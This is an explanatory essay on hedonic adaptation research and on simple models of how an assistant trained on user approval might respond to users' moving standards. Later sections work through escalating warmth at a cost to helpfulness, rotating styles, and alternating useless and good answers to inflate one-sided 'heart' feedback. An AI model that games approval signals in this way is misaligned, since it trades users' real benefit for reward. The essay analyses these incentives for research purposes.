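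In a companion study, *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) found that families who received a house were no more likely to aspire to better housing after 16 or 24 months than before. Rising ambition therefore doesn't seem to explain the fade. This evidence is indirect, because people could become harder to please about their roofs without planning to improve them. A more direct check would be to ask the families to rate the same description of an imaginary house at both dates. If that rating also fell, they had probably changed how they used the scale.

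Kahneman proposed a general version of the same suspicion, the aspiration treadmill, in which people's standards rise while their enjoyment holds steady. His own data on daily feelings did not support it. The meta-analysis of life events also points against it, because it mostly found stronger effects on judgments than on feelings. It is therefore unlikely that people generally keep feeling the full benefit of a change and only rate it by a stricter standard. This evidence doesn't rule out a shift in standards in some cases, because reports of feelings also use a scale, and people may come to mean something different by "often cheerful".

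People's standards also seem to adjust less readily than adaptation-level theory implies. Schimmack describes a 2014 study in which Bogart found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. Whether they were born with the disability mattered more than how long they had lived with it. If standards followed recent experience, people who acquired a disability decades ago should have become as satisfied as those born with one. Schimmack infers that people who acquire a disability still measure their lives against ideals they formed before they had it.

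For an assistant trained on star ratings, it matters whether a user has become a stricter rater or a less satisfied one. Only a less satisfied user has lost anything or would benefit from more enjoyable responses.

### How much of the set point survives

The psychologist Robert Cummins still defends a set point, in a modified form. On his account, which Luhmann and Intelisano summarise, the body regulates mood much as it regulates temperature. Each person's mood stays within a narrow band, perhaps between 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale. Habituation, reinterpreting bad news, money and friends all help keep it there. A severe enough blow can push mood out of the band, but it returns over time. Cummins interprets the lasting effects in the panel studies as failures of this system.

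Some evidence supports this view. Clark and colleagues found adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, childbirth and layoff, with unemployment among men the main exception. Luhmann and Intelisano also cite a meta-analysis in which stable influences accounted for 52% of the variation in life satisfaction and 42% of the variation in feelings. These are large shares, although the figure for personality was 83%. The theory's weakness is that it is hard to refute, because it can describe any lasting change as a failure that will eventually be corrected. Cummins's claim is also about mood, while most panels measure life satisfaction, so even seven years of low satisfaction after a disability may not count against it.

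Bruce Headey, by contrast, had helped develop an earlier equilibrium theory but came to argue that lasting changes in life satisfaction depend partly on people's choices, such as whom they marry and how they balance work and leisure. Luhmann and Intelisano suggest that Headey and Cummins may be explaining different things, since automatic processes could keep people's moods steady while their judgments of their lives can still change.

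Schimmack goes further and calls the pessimistic view that life changes are futile "wrong, but not entirely wrong". He thinks people judge their lives mainly against their ideals, and much less against the recent past. In his view, they stay dissatisfied while they lack a job or partner they want, and stay satisfied once they have one. Adaptation still occurs when ideals rise along with circumstances, as they may with income, or when the excitement of something new wears off.

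His strongest positive example is partnership. In the German panel, people who had a partner throughout an eight-year period averaged 7.27 out of 10 for life satisfaction, those who stayed single averaged 6.70, and those who started single and then found a lasting partner averaged 7.30. These figures suggest a gain that doesn't fade, but they compare different groups, and happier people may find partners more easily. The evidence on unemployment is stronger because researchers followed the same people into and out of work.

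Much of the remaining dispute is about which outcome to treat as normal. Cummins expects people to recover and looks for a special reason when they don't. Schimmack expects a lasting change in circumstances to have a lasting effect unless people's ideals change or most of the appeal was novelty. Both can accept that the happiness a wedding brings fades and that unemployment keeps making people unhappy. The evidence supports a working assumption between the two positions. Adaptation is usually partial, and its extent depends on the event, the person and the measure.

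## How the pleasure of a repeated thing fades

Marriage and unemployment affect people over years, but a user can rate a chatbot's answer within seconds of reading it and may read dozens more that week. Most evidence about adaptation on this shorter scale comes from experiments in which people eat the same food, hear the same song or watch the same video repeatedly over minutes or days. Galak and Redden (2018) review this work in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* and find that repeated exposure typically reduces enjoyment. They attribute the decline to signals from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own experience. A diner might tire of a dish because they are full, because its flavour now seems dull, or because they remember eating it every day this week.

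### Regularities of habituation

Psychologists have compiled ten characteristics of habituation, and Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, apply them to rewards. Several matter for repeated pleasures:

1. The response falls with repetition and eventually levels off.
2. It recovers at least partly after a pause. After several rounds of repetition and rest, though, it falls faster each time.
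3. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a change in the stimulus brings the response back.
4. An unrelated new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, which psychologists call dishabituation. This works less well each time.
5. Frequent or weak stimuli lose their effect faster than rare or strong ones. A very strong stimulus may show no visible decline.

Researchers established most of this list by studying reflexes, in which the stimulus comes before the response. A reward comes after the response, and standard learning theory implies that animals work harder when rewards come more often. Lloyd and colleagues argue that animals habituate to rewards too. In their experiments, animals worked to switch on a light but slowed down markedly within a single session. Fullness can't explain the decline, because an animal can't fill up on light. The animals also worked less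 when the light came on more often, the reverse of the usual result with food and water.

Lloyd and colleagues place all rewards on a continuum, from those people and animals habituate to slowly, such as food when hungry, to those they habituate to quickly, such as a light. They think most everyday rewards, including smiles and praise, are closer to the light. Their evidence about praise is thin. In earlier studies, people the experimenter had already praised before a task improved less in response to further praise. Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge that this could be habituation, or that these people could have needed less approval by then. If people do habituate quickly to praise, the pleasure of an assistant's compliments should fade sooner than the pleasure of its useful answers.

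### The same lunch and a different one

A food can lose its appeal because the eater is full or because the eater has had enough of that food in particular. Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, distinguished between these explanations. Thirty-two students tasted eight foods without swallowing, including chicken, walnuts, chocolate and white bread, and rated the pleasantness of each from −2 to +2. Each student then ate one of the foods until satisfied, and two minutes later tasted and rated all eight again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the other seven. After 20 minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26.

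Fullness may explain the small drop in every food's pleasantness, but most of the decline was specific to the food eaten. In *The time course of sensory specific satiety*, the drop was largest two minutes after eating, which suggests that it comes from tasting the food rather than digesting it. Cheese on a cracker, the best-liked food in that study, recovered some of its pleasantness within the hour.

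Rolls and colleagues found one exception, roast beef, which stayed pleasant to the students who had just eaten their fill of it. Only four students ate each food, so this result may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 24 students ate either sausages or cheese on crackers and then received an unexpected second course. Their liking for the food they had eaten fell by 1.06 points, while their liking for other foods hardly changed. Students who then got the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it, but those who got the same food again ate only 1,394. The more a student's liking for the second-course food had fallen, the less they ate of it (a correlation of 0.68). The lower ratings therefore reflected more than a stricter use of the scale, an explanation that was hard to rule out for the slum families' ratings of their roofs.

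The effect on how much people eat is less well established than the effect on ratings. In *The time course of sensory specific satiety*, people ate similar amounts whether the second course was the same food or a different one. But *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* describes experiments in which people ate a third more when they had sandwiches with four different fillings than when every sandwich was the same. People also ate more yoghurt when given three varieties than when given only one, even if that one was their favourite.

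The decline also spreads to similar foods, so a replacement has to differ enough from the original to avoid it. Eating sausages made the students like chicken less, while sweet foods such as cookies and raisins became slightly more appealing.

### Interruptions that improve a programme

If habituation lowers enjoyment, a break should restore some of it. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, tested this with advertisements, a kind of break most viewers dislike. They showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, either with its original advertisements or without them. The students then compared it with a similar sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who saw the advertisements preferred *Taxi* (0.92), while those who didn't preferred *Happy Days* (−0.90). A separate group, who only read a description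 of the experience, predicted the opposite pattern.

Dull advertisements could have made *Taxi* look better by contrast. To test this, Nelson and colleagues interrupted a cartoon with an advertisement that people liked at least as much as the cartoon, and the break still increased their enjoyment. They then showed 140 students a three-minute documentary about ducks and two advertisements. The advertisements came either before and after the documentary or in the middle of it. On a nine-point scale, the uninterrupted viewers rated the first half 4.06 and the second half 3.53. The interrupted viewers' ratings fell from 4.14 to 3.94, a drop that could be due to chance. Nelson and Meyvis had earlier found that a break also made people enjoy a massage chair and a looped fragment of a song more.

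Some of these results are statistically fragile. The overall benefit of interruption had a p-value of 0.043 in the duck experiment and 0.041 in a similar one that alternated between two documentaries. Both are just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the effect could easily fail to appear in a repeat with new viewers.

The most informative experiment tested whether a break helps only when enjoyment is fading. Nelson and colleagues picked two of six Bollywood dance sequences: the one that viewers tired of fastest and one that they hardly tired of at all. Interrupting the tiring sequence with advertisements raised its average rating from 3.41 to 5.35. Advertisements made no clear difference to the other sequence, a faster and more dynamic dance, which scored 5.15 with them and 5.38 without. Viewers also rated the sequences as they watched, and their enjoyment fell reliably only when they saw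 the tiring sequence without a break.

Age may matter too. In an online experiment, people aged 35 or under enjoyed a cartoon more with an interruption (6.2 against 5.2), while older people enjoyed it less (5.7 against 6.4). Nelson and colleagues had predicted that older viewers would adapt more slowly, but the difference between the age groups was not quite statistically significant.

### When repetition does little harm

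An average decline hides differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes between people whose enjoyment stays flat, those whose enjoyment falls steadily and those whose enjoyment drops almost at once.

Pace also matters. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, found in three experiments that people who consumed things continuously preferred variety, even to repeats of something they liked better. When the researchers slowed the pace, people preferred the repeats. Experiments by Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *How consumers continue enjoying their favorite experiences*, suggest that thoughts can speed up recovery, since people who were sick of something recovered faster if they recalled the variety of similar things they had experienced since. In the researchers' example, someone tired of a favourite song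 could think about all the other songs they have listened to. Neither the song nor the listener's hearing has changed, so part of the boredom must have come from how the listener thought about the song.

In *Bored?*, the psychologist Ed O'Brien (2026) makes a similar argument about meaning. He describes an experiment in which people spent $5 a day in the same way for five days. Those who bought themselves a treat, such as the same coffee each day, lost their pleasure in it faster than those who gave the money away, for instance in a café's tip jar. In another experiment, people enjoyed popcorn more when they ate it with chopsticks, but the gimmick had stopped working by the second round.

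O'Brien also asked visitors leaving a museum's genetics exhibit how much they would enjoy going straight round again. They expected the second visit to be duller, but visitors who did go round again enjoyed it more than predicted. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) reports seven studies with a total of 3,356 people and concludes that many repeat experiences are less dull than people expect.

This seems to contradict Nelson and colleagues, who think that people usually underestimate how much they will adapt. The difference may lie in what people repeat. A museum exhibit contains details that visitors missed the first time, so the second visit is partly new, but a looped fragment of a song has almost nothing left to discover. The number of repetitions may then matter less than how much of the experience repeats. An assistant's fiftieth answer usually concerns a new question, so its content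 repeats much less than its tone and format do, and if users tire of anything, it may well be the tone.

### Does repetition create a need for more?

Habituation makes a pleasure weaker. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) also claimed that the nervous system automatically counteracts many strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, and that repetition strengthens this opposing response. A pleasant stimulus sets off a quick primary response, the a-process. This triggers an opposing b-process, which starts later and fades more slowly. The person feels the difference between the two, a − b.

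Luhmann and Intelisano illustrate the theory with a couple on an early date. Their excitement peaks when they meet and settles to a milder pleasure during the evening. When they part, the pleasant response (the a-process) stops but the opposing one (the b-process) lingers, so they feel sad until it fades. In the original theory, repetition leaves the a-process unchanged, but the b-process grows, starts earlier and lasts longer. Disuse weakens the b-process again.

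An opposing response that grows with repetition produces both tolerance and withdrawal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug at first causes a pleasant response of 10 and an opposing response of 3. The user feels 7 while the drug lasts and −3 just after it ends. After many doses, the opposing response has grown to 8, so the user feels only 2 during the same dose and −8 just after. To feel 7 again, the user needs a dose that produces a pleasant response of 15, and continued use may strengthen the opposing response further.

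Luhmann and Intelisano point out that, unlike Helson's adaptation level, the neutral level in Solomon and Corbit's theory doesn't move. A person returns to it once the opposing response has died away.

*The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) uses the theory to explain contrast, tolerance and withdrawal. The theory has held up best for addictive drugs. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (2013) defends it and links the opposing response to weaker reward circuits and the recruitment of the brain's stress systems. But in this version, unlike the original, the pleasant response also weakens with use.

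Even for drugs, something other than withdrawal may keep people addicted. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes the withdrawal account as a dominant view of the twentieth century. In Berridge and Robinson's rival account, wanting can grow while liking does not, so a person can crave a drug without being in withdrawal. This helps explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, when disuse should have weakened the opposing response.

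The theory has much less support as an account of mild pleasures. The food and television experiments measured how much people enjoyed something but didn't check for a low mood afterwards. Ordinary habituation would produce the same loss of enjoyment without an after-reaction. A 2026 simulation, *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders*, closely reproduces Solomon and Corbit's curves, but this shows only that a model can generate them, not that people's feelings follow them.

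A fading pleasure also doesn't always create a demand for a larger dose. Rolls and colleagues found that students who had tired of sausages ate less of them and were happy to eat something else. This is evidence of an appetite for novelty, rather than the appetite for stronger doses seen in drug tolerance.

### A moving standard in two equations

A simple model of the moving standard needs three quantities. Let x be the quality of what a person receives, A the person's adaptation level, and r the reaction:

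r = x − A

After each experience, the standard moves part of the way towards what the person has just received:

A ← A + α(x − A)

The arrow means "becomes", and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the standard changes. If α is 0.5, the standard closes half the gap each time. A is therefore a running average of past experiences in which the latest count most. Helson's formula used a weighted geometric mean, a different kind of average, but the principle is the same.

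Adaptation is complete under this rule. If quality stays constant, A catches up with it and the reaction returns to zero. For partial adaptation, the person subtracts only a fraction φ of the standard:

r = x − φA

Once A reaches x, the reaction settles at (1 − φ)x. Setting φ to 1 gives the hedonic treadmill, and setting it to 0 removes adaptation.

Suppose a person has long received quality 5. Quality then rises to 7, stays there for a long time, and drops back to 5. With α = 0.5, the reactions are as follows.

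| Encounter | Quality x | Standard A | Complete adaptation (φ = 1) | Partial adaptation (φ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| First after it | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Third | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 7 | 6.75 | 0.25 | 2.95 |
| Much later | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| First after the drop | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.8 |

With complete adaptation, the whole gain disappears. With partial adaptation, the reaction jumps by 2.0 and then settles 0.8 above where it began, so 40% of the gain lasts. In both cases, quality 5 feels worse after the drop than it used to, which is a contrast effect. When adaptation is complete, quality would have to rise by 1 at every encounter indefinitely to keep the reaction at 2, which is the hedonic treadmill.

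The rule leaves out several laboratory findings. To match them, it would need separate standards for sausages and cookies, with some spillover from sausages to chicken. The standard also changes only when a new experience arrives, so a pause has no effect unless the modeller lets A drift back over time. The rule reduces strong and weak pleasures by the same proportion, although people tend to habituate less to strong stimuli. It also doesn't make people less sensitive to differences, since a higher A lowers every reaction by the same amount.

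An average might also be the wrong standard. Luhmann and Intelisano describe an alternative, range-frequency theory, in which people judge a new experience by where it falls between the worst and best they remember and by how many earlier experiences it beats. Suppose a user has seen nine answers of quality 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the next one has quality 4. That equals the average, so it should feel neutral if the average is the standard. Under range-frequency theory, the answer is marked down for falling below 5, the midpoint of the range, but marked up for beating five of the nine earlier answers. On this theory, a single brilliant answer could make many ordinary ones seem worse by stretching the range, even if it barely moved the average.

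Despite these gaps, the simple rule explains why people might prefer rising payments to falling ones. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which people did, even when the rising payments added up to less. If the standard starts at 3 and α = 0.5, payments of 3, 4 and 5 produce reactions of 0, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5. The same payments in reverse order produce reactions of 2, 0 and −1, which add up to 1.

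If A stands for the reward a person expects, then r is what learning researchers call a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Gershman cites a 2014 analysis by Rutledge and colleagues in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how people said they felt from moment to moment during a gambling task. A player who wins £5 after expecting £1 should therefore be happier than one who wins £5 after expecting £10. The finding supports the first equation, in which people react to a gain relative to a standard. It is weaker support for the second, because a player can also form a high standard from the odds of a gamble, without a long run of wins.

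### Why a mind might work this way

A standard that rises with every success seems a poor design for a creature that wants to be happy. The simulations by Dubey and colleagues suggest that it can be a good design for one that has to learn. In symbols, the three-part reward of their agents is

f = w₁R + w₂(R − Q) + w₃(R − ρ)

where R is the task reward, Q the agent's current estimate of what the action is worth, and ρ the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues then searched for the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the aspiration level that led agents to collect the most task reward over their lifetimes.

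In one task, the agent had to find food on a grid of 49 squares and could then stay on the square with the food and keep eating. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent that received only the task reward collected 1,322 units on average, compared with 2,097 for the best agent that received only the aspiration term.

A corridor of four squares with food at the far end shows why an aspiration level helps an agent explore. An empty square gives no reward, so without an aspiration level, tried and untried squares both have a value of zero and the agent wanders at random. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each visit to an empty square scores −0.95. Untried squares are still valued at zero, which is now higher than the value of the tried ones, so the agent keeps moving until it reaches the food.

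This benefit came from a fixed aspiration, not from adaptation. The term that does adapt, R − Q, added little in the same task, where agents that received only this term collected 1,447 units. It was more useful when the food moved every 1,250 steps. In that version, the task-only agent collected 840 units, the expectation-only agent 1,483, the aspiration-only agent 2,669, and an agent with both comparisons 2,846. Results varied widely between runs, but the corridor again shows the mechanism. The task-only agent's value for the food square can climb to 100, and after the food has gone, it takes many fruitless visits to bring that value down. With both comparisons, the value levels off at about 1, so the agent soon looks elsewhere. By analogy, a person who no longer delights in a familiar source of reward may find it easier to leave when the rewards stop.

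In a task with ten options whose payoffs drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. The agent that did this collected about 7% more task reward than the task-only agent, but the number representing its happiness kept falling.

Comparison was harmful when rewards were scarce and aspirations went unchecked. On a grid of 169 squares, agents that used only the aspiration term sometimes learned to avoid the food. In a simplified version, each meal sent the agent back to its starting square, which gave no reward and so fell short of the aspiration on every visit. The value of that square sank so low that the agent took long detours around the food to avoid returning. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because the agent came to expect little from the starting square and no longer lowered its value so much. Lowering the aspiration level halfway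 through also helped.

When ten options were almost equally good, agents with an aspiration level collected no more than the task-only agent and were "unhappy" throughout. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the paradox of choice, in which people with many similar options choose no better and are dissatisfied.

Other mechanisms besides dissatisfaction can make an agent explore. When the ten options had stable payoffs, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option collected more than any of the agents with aspirations. It fell behind them only after the payoffs suddenly changed. The simulations therefore show that a moving standard can help a simple learner, but they don't show that people evolved one for this reason.

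Dubey and colleagues also describe an argument from economics that doesn't depend on learning. If a creature can feel only a limited range of happiness and can't distinguish values that are very close together, evolution would favour feelings that adapt and depend on comparisons. A creature whose scale covered everything from starvation to a feast would feel almost no difference between two decent meals. If its scale shifted to cover only decent meals, it could tell which was better.

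Gershman applies a similar idea to the choice of goals. An agent that simply maximised reward would pick the nearest easy goal and repeat it forever, like someone who solves a maze and then keeps retracing the route. Gershman proposes that an agent should choose goals by their expected prediction error, V − V̂, where V is the value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of that value. Once the estimate is accurate, the difference is zero and the goal loses its pull. A more general version keeps some of the plain value:

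αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

Here α is the weight on plain value, not the speed of adaptation. The right-hand side has the same form as r = x − φA, with φ equal to 1 − α, and it equals αV once the estimate is accurate. In this model, partial adaptation is a compromise in which the agent looks for goals it hasn't mastered but still prefers better goals to worse ones when there is nothing left to learn.

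Gershman's evidence for the link with hedonic adaptation includes the 1978 lottery study, which is weak, and the food experiments by Rolls and colleagues, which are much stronger. The proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. Gershman leaves it to new experiments to test whether the proposal can predict the goals people choose and whether differences in α explain why some people are more easily satisfied with what they already know.

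## When fading satisfaction makes an optimizer escalate

In the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, the agent that learns is also the one whose standard moves. An assistant trained on approval is instead rewarded for the reactions of a user whose standard moves. The simple rule for the moving standard is enough to work out what such a system would do. The numbers below are invented for one imaginary user, so they show the direction of each mechanism's effect but not its strength in practice.

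The system chooses the quality x of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its reward is the user's reaction, r = x − A, where A is the user's current standard. After each answer, A moves a fraction α of the way towards x.

### A cap on the total reaction

After a reaction of r, the standard rises by α(x − A), which is just α times r. The system therefore pays for every point of reaction with α points of standard. Adding up all the rounds gives

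total reaction = (final A − initial A) / α

If quality can't exceed 10, a standard that starts below 10 can't exceed it either. With the standard A starting at 5 and α = 0.2, the reactions can't add up to more than (10 − 5) / 0.2 = 25, however many rounds the system gets. If it gives its best answer every time, the reactions are 5, 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, and their sum approaches 25. Over 1,000 rounds, that is an average of 0.025 per round.

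Dubey and colleagues saw something similar in simulation. An agent that received only reward minus expectation got small boosts on its first few visits to the food, and its "happiness" then stayed flat for the rest of its life. Gershman derives a mathematical result closely related to the cap, in which a long sum of prediction errors reduces to the true value minus the estimate because the intermediate terms cancel. Gershman holds the estimate fixed while taking the sum, whereas the user's standard keeps moving, but both sums depend only on their endpoints.

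If higher quality carries no penalty, the best plan is to offer the maximum, 10, in every round, even when the number of rounds is limited, because this leaves the final standard as high as possible. A system that starts at the maximum cannot escalate. Fading satisfaction therefore produces escalation only when something else is present, such as a target, a penalty for quality or a gap in the data.

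The cap also weakens the system's incentive to produce good output at all. One extra point of quality in a single round raises the reward by 1 immediately, then lowers it by 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on in later rounds, because the user's standard is slightly higher than it would have been. Those losses add up to 1, so in the long run the system gains nothing from a one-off improvement.

Partial adaptation removes the cap. The reaction is now r = x − φA, and the total becomes

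total reaction = (final A − initial A) / α + (1 − φ) × (sum of A over all rounds)

The first part has the same limit as before, but the second keeps growing for as long as the system runs, and it grows faster when quality is high. These are the totals over 100 rounds, with A starting at 5 and α = 0.2:

| | Quality 5 throughout | Quality 10 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Complete adaptation (φ = 1) | 0 | 25 |
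| Partial adaptation (φ = 0.6) | 200 | 415 |

When people adapt only partially, better quality continues to increase the reward. Most evidence suggests that people do adapt only partially, so the strict cap is best treated as an extreme case.

### A shift that cancels

When the user's standard rises, their reactions to two competing answers fall equally, so they are as likely as before to pick the better one. If the system learns from these choices, the rise doesn't change its training signal or make it escalate. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that the same is true of rankings of more than two answers.

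The same holds for absolute ratings if the system simply picks whichever available answer would get the highest rating now.

Training on paired comparisons can still make an assistant's answers better or warmer. If people keep preferring the warmer answer, training makes the assistant warmer until they stop. But this would happen even if users never tired of anything.

The cancellation depends on developers comparing only answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied what happens when developers instead pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. They adjusted each answer's score by subtracting the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This did not change the order of the answers within each prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the answers selected when they kept the top 30% of the pool,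 depending on which of six reward models scored them. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

Uneven adaptation would shift scores in a way similar to what Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe, though they weren't studying adaptation. If users had become hard to please with letters but not with poems, letters would score lower and drop out of the training data, even though no one had changed their mind about which letters were better.

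Developers have met a version of this problem in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to train on the prompts the model handled worst, and considered picking those with the lowest average reward scores. But long conversations got low scores regardless of quality, so this method over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. The team instead picked the prompts whose answers varied most in score, a measure that doesn't change when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount.

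If users become less sensitive, so that the differences in reward between answers shrink, training changes the assistant less, which is the opposite of escalation. Under the standard penalty that keeps an assistant close to its earlier version, training multiplies the odds of producing answer A rather than answer B by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.6.

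### Holding a target

A target does produce escalation. Suppose the system must keep the user's reaction at +1, starting from a standard of 5 and with α = 0.2. The first answer needs a quality of 6. The standard then rises to 5.2, so the next answer needs 6.2. Quality has to keep rising by 0.2 every round, and after 20 rounds it reaches the ceiling of 10. From then on the reaction fades by a fifth each round, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and so on.

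The reactions add up to 20 during the climb and 5 afterwards, for a total of 25, the same as for a system that offered 10 from the first day. This system spreads the total evenly, and it climbs only because of the target.

Such targets most likely come from people. For example, a manager might insist that the average rating never fall below 4.5, and engineers would then have to find a way to restore it each time users got used to the last improvement. The aspiration levels that Dubey and colleagues gave their agents didn't have this effect, because they applied to a task reward that never faded. A meal worth 1 exceeds an aspiration of 0.9 every time the agent finds it. A target can also be too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would count an empty square as a success and would probably never find the food.

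With partial adaptation, the system can sustain a modest target because the quality it needs eventually levels off. If φ = 0.6, a user accustomed to quality 5 reacts with a steady 2. To raise that to 3, the system must first offer 6, as before, but the quality it needs then levels off at 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5. A target of 5 would need a quality of 12.5, which is out of reach, so the system would climb to the ceiling and then fall short.

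Developers also often require each version of a model to beat the one before it, so scores have to keep rising even if users don't adapt. After one of their versions did badly with users, Nie and colleagues concluded that the reward model should prefer a new version's answers to the old one's about 60% of the time, and treated anything above 65% as a sign of overfitting. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate means a gain of about 0.41 points. If preferences stayed fixed, eight such steps would add up to 3.2 points, and the latest version would beat the original 96% of the time. Meta keeps retraining its reward models, so real gains don't add up this neatly.

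### Where the climb stops

Increasing an appealing feature usually makes something else worse. In Han and colleagues' tests, the assistant that drew 28% more hearts also scored about 16% lower on helpfulness. A milder version drew 9.7% more hearts and scored about 4% lower, so it lost less helpfulness per extra heart. These are only two data points, but one would expect the loss per heart to grow as the feature is increased.

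To represent this, let s be the strength of a feature such as warmth. The system now maximises

u(s − A) − c(s)

where u is the user's response and c is the cost. The response has diminishing returns, so the first bit of extra warmth pleases more than the tenth, while each further step costs more than the one before. The system does best where a little more strength would add as much cost as response, which is where u′(s − A) = c′(s).

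Take u(z) = 1 − e^(−z) and c = s²/4. The condition becomes e^(−(s − A)) = s/2, and the chosen strength depends on the user's standard as follows:

| User's standard A | Chosen strength s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2.00 |

For a user who is new to warmth, the system chooses a strength of 0.85. As the user gets used to it, their standard rises, the system gives more warmth, and the standard rises again. But each increase in strength is smaller than the rise in the standard that prompted it, so the standard catches up with the strength, and both stop rising at 2. In general, they stop at the strength s where u′(0) = c′(s).

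The system escalates here because extra warmth adds little while the user's standard is low and they are already well pleased, but makes a large difference once the standard is so high that the same warmth barely meets it. If the response were a straight line, u(z) = z, extra warmth would always add the same amount, and the system would choose a strength of 2 from the first day.

The climb lowers the system's net reward from 0.39 to −1. At the start, the user's response adds 0.57 and the penalty is 0.18. By the end, the user no longer reacts to the warmth and the penalty is 1. Never offering warmth would have given a net reward of 0.

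A system that planned ahead would avoid much of this, because it would count the future cost of raising the user's standard. If it values each round 10% less than the one before, and α = 0.2, the end point satisfies

u′(0) × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + αγ) = c′(s)

with γ = 0.9. The strength then settles at about 0.71, which is below even the shortsighted system's opening choice. So this sort of escalation comes from adaptation and shortsightedness together. Shortsighted training is common. Nie and colleagues, for instance, give the model a fixed piece of conversation and optimise only the next reply. Nothing in that procedure would teach a model to hold back today in order to please the same user next month.

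### Rotating between styles

So far the user has had a single standard for every answer. But the students who tired of sausages were still happy to eat cookies, and a user might similarly tire of one style of answer but not another.

Suppose the system has a warm style worth 10 and a dry style worth 8, and the user has a separate standard for each, both starting at 0. Each time the system uses a style, the standard for that style moves halfway to the style's value (α = 0.5). Each round a style goes unused, its standard halves. If the system repeats the warm style, the reactions are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards 0. If it alternates, the reactions start at 10, 8, 7.5 and 6 and settle at 6.67 for the warm style and 5.33 for the dry one, an average of 6.

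Even alternating the warm style with a filler worth nothing would raise the average to 3.33, just as dull advertisements made a sitcom more enjoyable.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, analyse this problem for systems that recommend things like songs. In their model, as in the earlier *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017), the reward from an option falls as the system repeats it and recovers when the system stops showing it. They prove that when all the options are equally good and equally tiring, the best plan is to cycle through them in order. A system that picks the most rewarding option each time will do this without knowing how quickly people tire.

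When the options differ, always picking the one that is best at the moment can yield less total reward. In one example, the better option stays slightly ahead until the final round, so a system that picks this way never rests it. The system would have earned more by using the weaker option once, in the second-to-last round, so that the better one could recover.

Rotation is a search for novelty that doesn't require either style to get stronger. To rotate well, an assistant needs some record of what each user has seen. Without one, it could choose a style at random for each answer, but this sometimes repeats a style, and the average reaction in the example drops from 6 to 4.5.

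Variety is worthwhile only if adaptation is strong enough. If users subtract only a fraction φ of each standard, repeating the warm style earns 10 − 10φ per round and alternating earns 9 − 3φ. Repeating earns more when φ is below 1/7, or about 0.14, so someone who hardly tires of the warm style should keep getting it.

### Bad answers that make good ones look better

In all the cases above, a disappointing answer lowers the system's reward as much as a pleasing one raises it. In many feedback channels, though, a delighted user may leave a heart, but a disappointed one often does nothing.

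Suppose the system's reward counts only positive reactions. Answers with a constant quality of 10 soon earn no reward. If the system instead alternates between answers worth 0 and 10, with α = 0.5, each bad answer lowers the user's standard to 3.33, and the good answer after it gets a reaction of 6.67. The next bad answer gets −6.67, which the reward leaves out. The average reward is 3.33 per round, compared with 0 for constant quality, even though the user's average reaction is still 0 and half of the answers are useless.

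If disappointments count in the reward with weight w, compared with a weight of 1 for pleasures, alternating earns 3.33 × (1 − w), which is positive when w is less than 1 and negative when w is more than 1. Alternating also needs strong adaptation to beat constant quality. With φ = 0.6 and w = 0, both policies earn exactly 4 per round, and for any smaller φ constant quality is better.

Shops faced this problem before chatbots did. A customer who has got used to big discounts may not buy at a small one, and the shop sees only that the customer didn't buy. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, worked with an American home-decor retailer that emails its customers a daily coupon for 10% to 20% off. Their algorithm estimated how likely each customer was to buy with each coupon, then chose the coupon with the highest expected revenue that day, subject to a budget.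 In a test on more than 20 million customers, it raised revenue by 4.5%.

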